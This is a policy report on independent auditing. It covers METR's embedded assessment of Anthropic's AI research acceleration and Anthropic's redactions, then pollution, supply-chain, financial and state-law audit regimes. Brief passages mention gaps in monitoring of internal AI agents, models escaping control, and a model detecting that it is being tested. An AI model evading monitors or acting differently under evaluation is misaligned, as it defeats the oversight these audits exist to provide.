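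METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Transluce's pilot is about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but it includes some AAL-2 material, such as the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. METR takes no money from Anthropic, which meets one condition for AAL-3, but it lacks the authority to examine whatever it chooses.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

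METR's first big assessment inside Anthropic began on 12 August 2026, two months before the company announced the employee-like access. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. If each generation of AI helps build the next one sooner, the company and everyone else have less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

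Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews, studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Eleven weeks at this staffing is roughly 1,100 hours, less than twice the time it took to test one email-drafting application at Standard Chartered.

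The main public evidence is an index of how capable Anthropic's models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the original index to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. To measure acceleration, METR compared how fast the index grew in two periods:

acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth from March 2024 to October 2025

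METR obtained an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration would be 1.9 if, for example, the index had risen by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 points a year in the second. The comparison assumes that a one-point gain means the same amount of progress at the top of the index as lower down, which is hard to verify.

METR then repeated the calculation with other reasonable choices and got results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

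Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended work such as deciding what to research.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers this share substantially uncertain too. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

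The index is good evidence that progress has sped up, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 only modestly supports a doubling. METR also relied on other evidence, most of which Anthropic did not let it publish.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

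METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing evidence includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This gap is important because whether the acceleration continues depends largely on whether Anthropic runs into a limit that AI cannot help with, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Readers can learn that METR found no clear bottleneck, but not how hard it looked or how close it came to a different conclusion.

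METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. This is a reason not to treat it as decisive. If Anthropic had published all of it, experts would probably still have disagreed about the exact figure, but they could have argued about the relevant evidence.

METR had accepted limits on disclosure before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared non-public information and their most capable internal models, then approved which of that information METR could disclose. The November assessment drew on figures that a rival would want, such as how much computing power Anthropic uses in each part of training.

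### The August risk report

During the same visit, METR checked Anthropic's public statements about how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic had said in its August 2026 risk report that the speedup was substantial but that the pace had not yet doubled.

METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version was 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

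The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it understated the acceleration because a reader would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be higher. With an estimate of 1.97 and a realistic margin of error, the true figure is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal reading of the assessment and the policy, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

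Nobody outside the company could have found this discrepancy from the public report alone. METR found it by comparing two versions of one document, which required access but little technical skill. Anthropic had the right to redact the comparison but let METR publish it.

### What an outsider can check

Readers can use METR's published reasoning to check how it defined the two periods, how the estimate changes with the method, and whether a figure of about 2 is a fair summary. Anyone can also check the benchmark scores of released models by running the same tests.

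This is of limited use because the acceleration shows up most clearly in Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests on those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores and METR's judgement that the scores are sound.

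The reader must also trust that the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion and that the 15 or so interviews were frank. METR has to trust that Anthropic's data are genuine and complete. METR's staff could compare records and ask employees about discrepancies, so inventing figures would be risky for Anthropic. But like an AAL-2 auditor, they could not rule out careful deception.

### Closeness to the company

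Gyges (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published four days after Amodei's promise. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw altogether. The auditors of the French implant maker PIP also grew close to the company they inspected, and played down the faults they found.

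Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR meets this test. It accepts donations but takes no payment from AI companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could fund its work even if it lost Anthropic's goodwill. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest.

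Financial rules do not cover friendship or an evaluator's wish to be invited back. An evaluator whose reputation and research depend on access to unreleased models has a reason to go easy on the company that provides it, even if the company pays it nothing. METR also accepts free use of the models, though it used them mostly to analyse data for the assessment.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026, before the employee-like access began, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the models. In November it published the criticism of the August report. A captured evaluator probably would not have published either criticism. The finding that research is twice as fast is weaker evidence, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to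 the public and some investors would welcome rapid progress.

METR's critical reports show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but outsiders cannot tell whether it softened other findings. A second evaluator with the same access could check by repeating part of the work.

### Redaction as a commercial choice

A company has a commercial reason to keep secret any information that could help its rivals. Anthropic could therefore give the same reason for the redactions whether its motive was safety or competition. The two motives can also coincide, because if faster AI development is dangerous, then publishing a method that lets other companies speed up is dangerous too.

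Companies also have security reasons to limit what information leaves their premises. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

METR responds to the problem by publishing what it calls a redaction summary. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. These rights make it harder for a company to conceal that it has withheld information, but they don't let readers judge whether a particular redaction was justified.

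That would take a reader with more authority. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give their full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI provides for sharing them with the board and executives. Mowshowitz accepts that the assessment at Anthropic would not have happened without redactions, but supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A regulator with technical staff could more routinely read the full evidence and check that the public summary is fair.

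### A small pool of evaluators

METR is working inside both companies. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were also among the many people who wrote the paper that proposed the assurance levels. The same few organisations are therefore designing the standards and doing much of the work, at least partly because hardly anyone else can. If they all overlook the same problem, a second opinion from within the group may not reveal it.

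Gyges's complaint about staffing is fair for an assessment done by the equivalent of two and a half people. They were able to answer one question about the pace of research, but a team that size could not examine a frontier developer's security, training, internal use and decision-making at the same time, which Amodei's description of the role seems to require. Six people can do more, but they still have to choose which areas to examine.

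Evaluators may find it harder to recruit specialists than to raise money. METR's $71 million would pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits at an estimated $1 million or more each, but METR also needs the money for research and other work, and it recruits from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies. Anthropic is trying to widen the pool of evaluators by bringing in SecureBio, Accenture and possibly Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let less experienced evaluators take over some of the work.

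### Access that a company can withdraw

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said their presence was the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic, whereas a bank's supervisors work for a regulator, so the bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their report.

The evaluators have some protection against losing access, because both companies made their promises in public and would be embarrassed to end it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026, in Clubic) also reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto. This gives METR some influence even if the companies dislike it.

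A company could also reduce access gradually by refusing more requests, approving staff who are more compliant or redacting more each time, without any single step causing a scandal. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests helps protect against this, and METR could adopt it at Anthropic if it has not already. A law that made audits compulsory would go further, since the company could no longer decide whether to have an evaluator.

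The bank comparison exaggerates what METR can do now. METR can find a problem and tell people about it, within limits that Anthropic sets, but someone else has to act on what it finds.

### Past facts, present controls and future risk

Deep access helps most with claims about the past. If a company states that it ran a test in June, that the model scored 40%, and that managers saw the result before release, an evaluator can read the logs, rerun a sample and ask the managers. METR's finding about the August report was of this type, because METR compared what Anthropic had written publicly and privately and did not need to forecast anything.

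Claims about present controls are harder to verify. An evaluator may need to know whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of its models, who can switch it off, and what happens after an alarm. Interviews and tests show more about how these controls work in practice than documents, which describe how they should work. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. An outsider with only black-box access to the models could not have prompted this change. Still, the evaluator can examine only some of the controls, and the company may change them the following month, so any finding needs a date and regular follow-up.

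Deep access helps least with future risk. METR could agree that the July models posed a low risk because the models already existed and it could study evidence about them. Whether Anthropic's research will be three times as fast in a year depends on computing power, future discoveries and decisions nobody has made yet. METR's researchers saw the company's internal data and forecasts and remained very uncertain, as did Anthropic's own researchers. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

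Evaluators who stay inside a company for several years could at least measure how accurate its forecasts are. METR could record Anthropic's predictions for each new model, compare them with the results, and publish how often they were too high or too low without revealing the predictions. If the forecasts had repeatedly been too low, a regulator would know to treat the next reassuring one with caution.

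## Who chooses and pays the auditor, in Indian pollution control and in company accounts

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which is unusual. Employers in New York, online platforms in the EU, makers of medical devices and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose their own auditor and pay its fee. An auditor that reports a fault may lose the client to a rival that would have overlooked it. It can keep the client without lying by taking a smaller sample or accepting a weak explanation.

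Reputation and liability both discourage auditors from being lenient. Readers give little weight to a report from an auditor they know to be lenient. Courts can make an auditor pay for a bad report, as French courts did with TÜV Rheinland, and regulators can bar it from auditing. But both deterrents depend on somebody discovering that a report was wrong, which may take years. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers found out within days whether reports were wrong, and tested what happened when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

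### How pollution audits worked in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict because auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

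*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

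### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that were subject to audits by private firms. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
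- They sent engineers from local colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

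The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of these plants, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
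| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, but the backchecks found 59%. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Better auditors joining the new system does not fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them.

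Plants knew when an auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters harder that day, much as Volkswagen's cars were clean only in the laboratory. An auditor's honest reading would then look false when the colleges arrived unannounced. But extra filtering would not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

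### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants without separating the two.

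The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close plants, or ordered their power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

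Duflo and colleagues very tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The system did not lead more plants to submit an audit. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under it filed no report, much as before.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing them separately would have required many more plants.

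The bonuses for accuracy seem to have helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, and did not jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants outside the new system after a recent backcheck there, perhaps because they realised that they could be checked again.

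The changes probably also depended on one another. If only pay rose, auditors could pocket the extra money. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford the measurements. With backchecks but no random assignment, plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. A regulator that copied only the cheapest change should therefore not expect the full 80% reduction.

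Gujarat also had a numerical limit and a standard measurement method for each pollutant, an advantage that few AI regulators have. A second team could therefore sample the same pipe or chimney soon after the first and expect a similar result. Pollution varies from day to day, but the researchers averaged over several pollutants and many visits, and chance differences tend to cancel out. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for these plants' business, and the regulator could not use their readings to punish a plant, so plants had little reason to bribe the colleges.

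### How far reputation helped

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used the same data to study reputation, asking how honest auditors survived when most plants wanted a low reading. Of the 17 audit firms in the usual system whose accuracy could be measured, 15 reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found. But the firms differed widely, and a few were about right.

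Their answer is that relatively clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th percentile, and its clients faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. With only 17 auditors, the difference in audit fees could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, reputation supported only a few honest firms in a market where dirty plants valued a reputation for leniency and 29% of readings were false passes.

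### After the experiment

According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research, the regulator approved a reformed scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. The scheme included random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academics, but not bonuses for accuracy. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later found that problems remained. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, examined audits of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Some of the auditors' figures did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six audits calculated the plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. None of the audit reports were public. The review had no comparison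 group, and many of its plants were much larger than those in the experiment, so it cannot show whether random assignment had stopped working. It does show that an independently chosen auditor can still do poor work if the regulator doesn't follow up. The regulator had lost 223 posts in 2018 while the number of plants it oversaw kept growing.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment of auditors a national rule for environmental audits. It left fees to later guidelines. The rules still list audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how much choice of auditor owners will keep.

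### Factory audits in global supply chains

Many Western brands send auditors to the factories that make their goods, to check for abuses such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large audit company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory by different teams, which largely removes the effect of some factories being worse than others.

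Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. The researchers suggest that returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers or keep looking at the same things. Many factory workers were women, and auditors said in interviews that these workers spoke more openly to other women.

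This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody went back to check what the auditors had missed, so a longer list of violations could mean a more careful audit or a fussier one. The researchers also didn't assign the payer at random. However, the brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that this did not depend on how many violations a factory had. The result for payment is in the same direction as the Indian experiment's, in a different industry and in dozens of countries.

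The study also suggests that changing who pays is not enough. A brand could pay for the audit and still get a poor one if it sent the same untrained team every year. Auditors found more problems when they were experienced but fewer when they already knew the client, so the best policy may be to keep auditors in the profession and move them between clients.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

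Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both sets of fees. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents when regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

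Andersen could hardly have suffered more from lost reputation and legal liability, yet the prospect of these penalties had not prevented the audit failure. The firm's collapse also left only four large accounting firms, which makes it harder for a regulator to threaten any of them with closure. AI evaluation has a similar problem, since few organisations can examine a frontier developer.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, though the company still pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this.

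The Act's main innovation was to create a body to oversee auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit corporation, itself overseen by the SEC, registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. Listed companies and brokers fund it through pooled fees, an arrangement the auditors themselves lack. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, judges the overall system relatively effective.

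Every year, inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. They read the auditor's files and check whether it had enough evidence for its opinion. An inspection differs from a backcheck in Gujarat because the inspectors do not redo the company's accounts. A serious defect in an audit means the auditor had not done enough work to support its opinion. It does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

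### Whether inspection improved audits

Some countries long refused to let the American inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used this to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors it could not. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of managers adjusting profits. The two groups had not differed before inspections began. These measures of quality are indirect, and a nervous auditor might issue too many warnings, but the results suggest that the possibility of inspection changes how auditors work, as it did in Gujarat.

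The board's own defect rates are harder to interpret because inspectors deliberately choose many audits that look risky, so the rates overstate the problem in ordinary audits. Among all inspected firms, the share of audits with serious defects rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Ho (2025), in *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reports rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

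CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that the four firms improved that much in a year. If earlier trends had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 14% to 17%, and the author calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. Firms can privately ask the board or the SEC to change a draft finding, but the author admits that any suggestion that either body removed findings is speculation.

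Other evidence is mixed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its chair left in July, and only five afterwards. But inspectors still found serious defects in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected. So the inspectors had not become lenient with everyone, though they may still have been gentler with the largest firms. Outsiders cannot tell whether audits improved or inspections softened, because the drafts are secret. Inspection moves part of the independence problem from the auditor to the inspector, which also depends on others for its members and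 budget.

Auditors have also continued to miss enormous frauds. In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. EY said an elaborate fraud had deceived it, but for several years it had reportedly relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly for confirmation. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest organisations. As with the silicone orders at PIP, an auditor could have found strong evidence of the fraud by checking one fact with a source the company did not control.

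### What AI regulators could copy

A regulator could assign auditors and collect their fees centrally even if no one agrees on how to measure an AI system's safety. These two changes would remove the auditor's reason to please a client, whatever the audit covers. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from an approved pool according to their expertise, and funding the evaluators with a mix of public money and industry fees.

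This approach would suit New York's hiring audits well, because the calculation is fixed, many firms can do it, and a second auditor with the same records should get the same ratio. If the city assigned the auditor, employers could no longer look for one that would choose flattering data. But employers that denied using an automated hiring tool would still escape the audit, just as some plants in Gujarat never submitted a report.

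Setting a flat fee would be harder for other AI audits. Gujarat's textile plants were similar enough for one price to work. In Singapore's pilot, testing a bank's email application took about 20 times as long as testing a hospital's summaries, so a regulator would need a price for each type of work, or minimum hours like those for ISO/IEC 42001. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit would cost $1 million or more. If ten developers each needed one a year, and a second team repeated two of them in full, the pool would need at least $12 million, or $1.2 million per developer. The largest companies could afford that, but finding enough qualified evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, but a lottery among three or four evaluators would add little.

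Repeat measurement is the most demanding, because a second auditor must be able to reproduce the first one's result. For an AI system, both auditors would need the same version of the model with the same settings and filters, comparable test cases and the same scoring rules. The company would have to preserve the tested version, or a backcheck two weeks later might examine a different product.

Even then, the results of an honest audit and its backcheck will differ by chance. Suppose the hospital's triage tool misses 3% of urgent patients, and a lenient auditor reports only half the misses it finds. In a test with 200 urgent patients, the auditor might report three misses where the backcheck finds six, a gap that could easily be chance. Over 20 such audits, the auditor would report about 60 misses where the backchecks found about 120, which chance could not plausibly explain. A regulator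 could therefore judge an auditor's record long before it could prove that any one report was false. This requires auditors that do many similar audits, which is realistic for hiring tools or medical software but not for frontier models.

Much AI assurance also ends in a judgement. Two competent evaluators could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, so their disagreement would not show that either was biased. The accounting model is more useful here because an inspector can check whether the evaluator read the logs it cites, followed up on contradictions and had enough evidence for its conclusion. NTIA lists an oversight board for AI auditors among the ideas worth considering. Such a board would need standards for how much evidence is enough, but it could start without an agreed measure of safety.

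Neither approach helps much unless somebody acts on the results. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that risked closure. New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a more honest auditor there might change only the published number.

### The case for letting the client pay

Client-paid audits have practical advantages. A company can hire an auditor without waiting for an official to assign one. It can choose a firm that already understands its technology and keep that firm long enough to benefit from what it has learned. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors of complex businesses may need assignments longer than a year. Stein and colleagues warn that the most independent auditors may be less efficient and flexible than private firms.

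Letting companies choose and pay their auditors does not guarantee speed, however. European device makers do this, and they still faced long waits when too few notified bodies qualified. It avoids the public spending that audits by government staff require, but pooled fees can avoid it too, since they can also come from the industry.

The conflict matters less when the client itself relies on the result. A company that wants to find faults before launch has little reason to pay for a flattering test, and many of Singapore's deployers were probably in this position. The risk grows when a regulator, a customer or the public relies on a report that the auditee bought. Sometimes those readers can pay instead, as the brands did in the supply-chain study. Several hospitals considering the same triage tool could share the cost of one test and choose the laboratory themselves, without waiting for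 a new law.

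## American laws that require and license AI auditors

Hospitals can pool their money to test a product they may buy, but the public has no similar way to commission an audit of a frontier developer. In 2026, three American states passed laws on independent AI auditing.

| Law | What it does | Main date | Does anyone have to undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Makes large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
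| California AB 1405 | Creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from certain audits | 1 January 2029 | No |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" | 1 January 2028 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether to create a similar system | 1 November 2026 | No |

Illinois therefore requires audits but does not license auditors, and California does roughly the reverse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, noted in July that California had enacted none of the independent AI audit requirements its legislators had proposed.

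### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for SB 315 and the Senate voted 52 to 5 for it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the governor signed the bill on 7 July and that the frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no similar audit duty.

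As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The definition excludes very capable models trained with less computing power, and these models will become more common as training methods improve.

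From 2028 each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights from theft.

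The auditor must determine whether the company "substantially complied" with this part of the law. The company must follow its own framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, as in most of the earlier cases, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

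The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. The law does not mention access to the models themselves. An auditor could argue that it needs to run a model to check a claim, but the company would have some grounds to refuse.

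In the report, the auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the law and recommend how to prevent another. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them, and disclose the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor saw and any conflicts of interest.

The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that could harm cyber security, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions in the copy it gives them. Officials might therefore not see enough to judge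 whether a redaction was justified, although the law exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom of information requests.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to have an audit or follow the framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the company may worry more about the publicity. The emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that does not file a yearly disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, or does not correct false information in it.

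### What a compliance audit can conclude

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new frontier model, before release, for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. It releases three models in a year. The auditor reads the test logs, compares their dates with the release dates, and checks that the developer tested the versions customers received.

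| Model | Score | Date of the test | Did the developer keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | Nine days before release | Yes |
| June | 58% | Four days before release | Yes |
| October | 52% | Two days after release | No |

The auditor can report with confidence that the developer broke its promise in October, and can find out why, for example because a manager brought the release forward. Deep access is best at checking claims like these about past events. The auditor can also recommend that the developer block any model release until the test result is in the file.

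The table doesn't show that 60% is a sensible threshold. The June model came within two points of it, and on a test of 100 questions, chance could easily move a score by five points. To judge whether the promise was adequate, someone would have to consider whether the questions measure the skills a weapon-maker needs, whether a determined user could get better results from the model than the testers did, and whether the model detected that it was being tested. Competent experts might disagree on these points.

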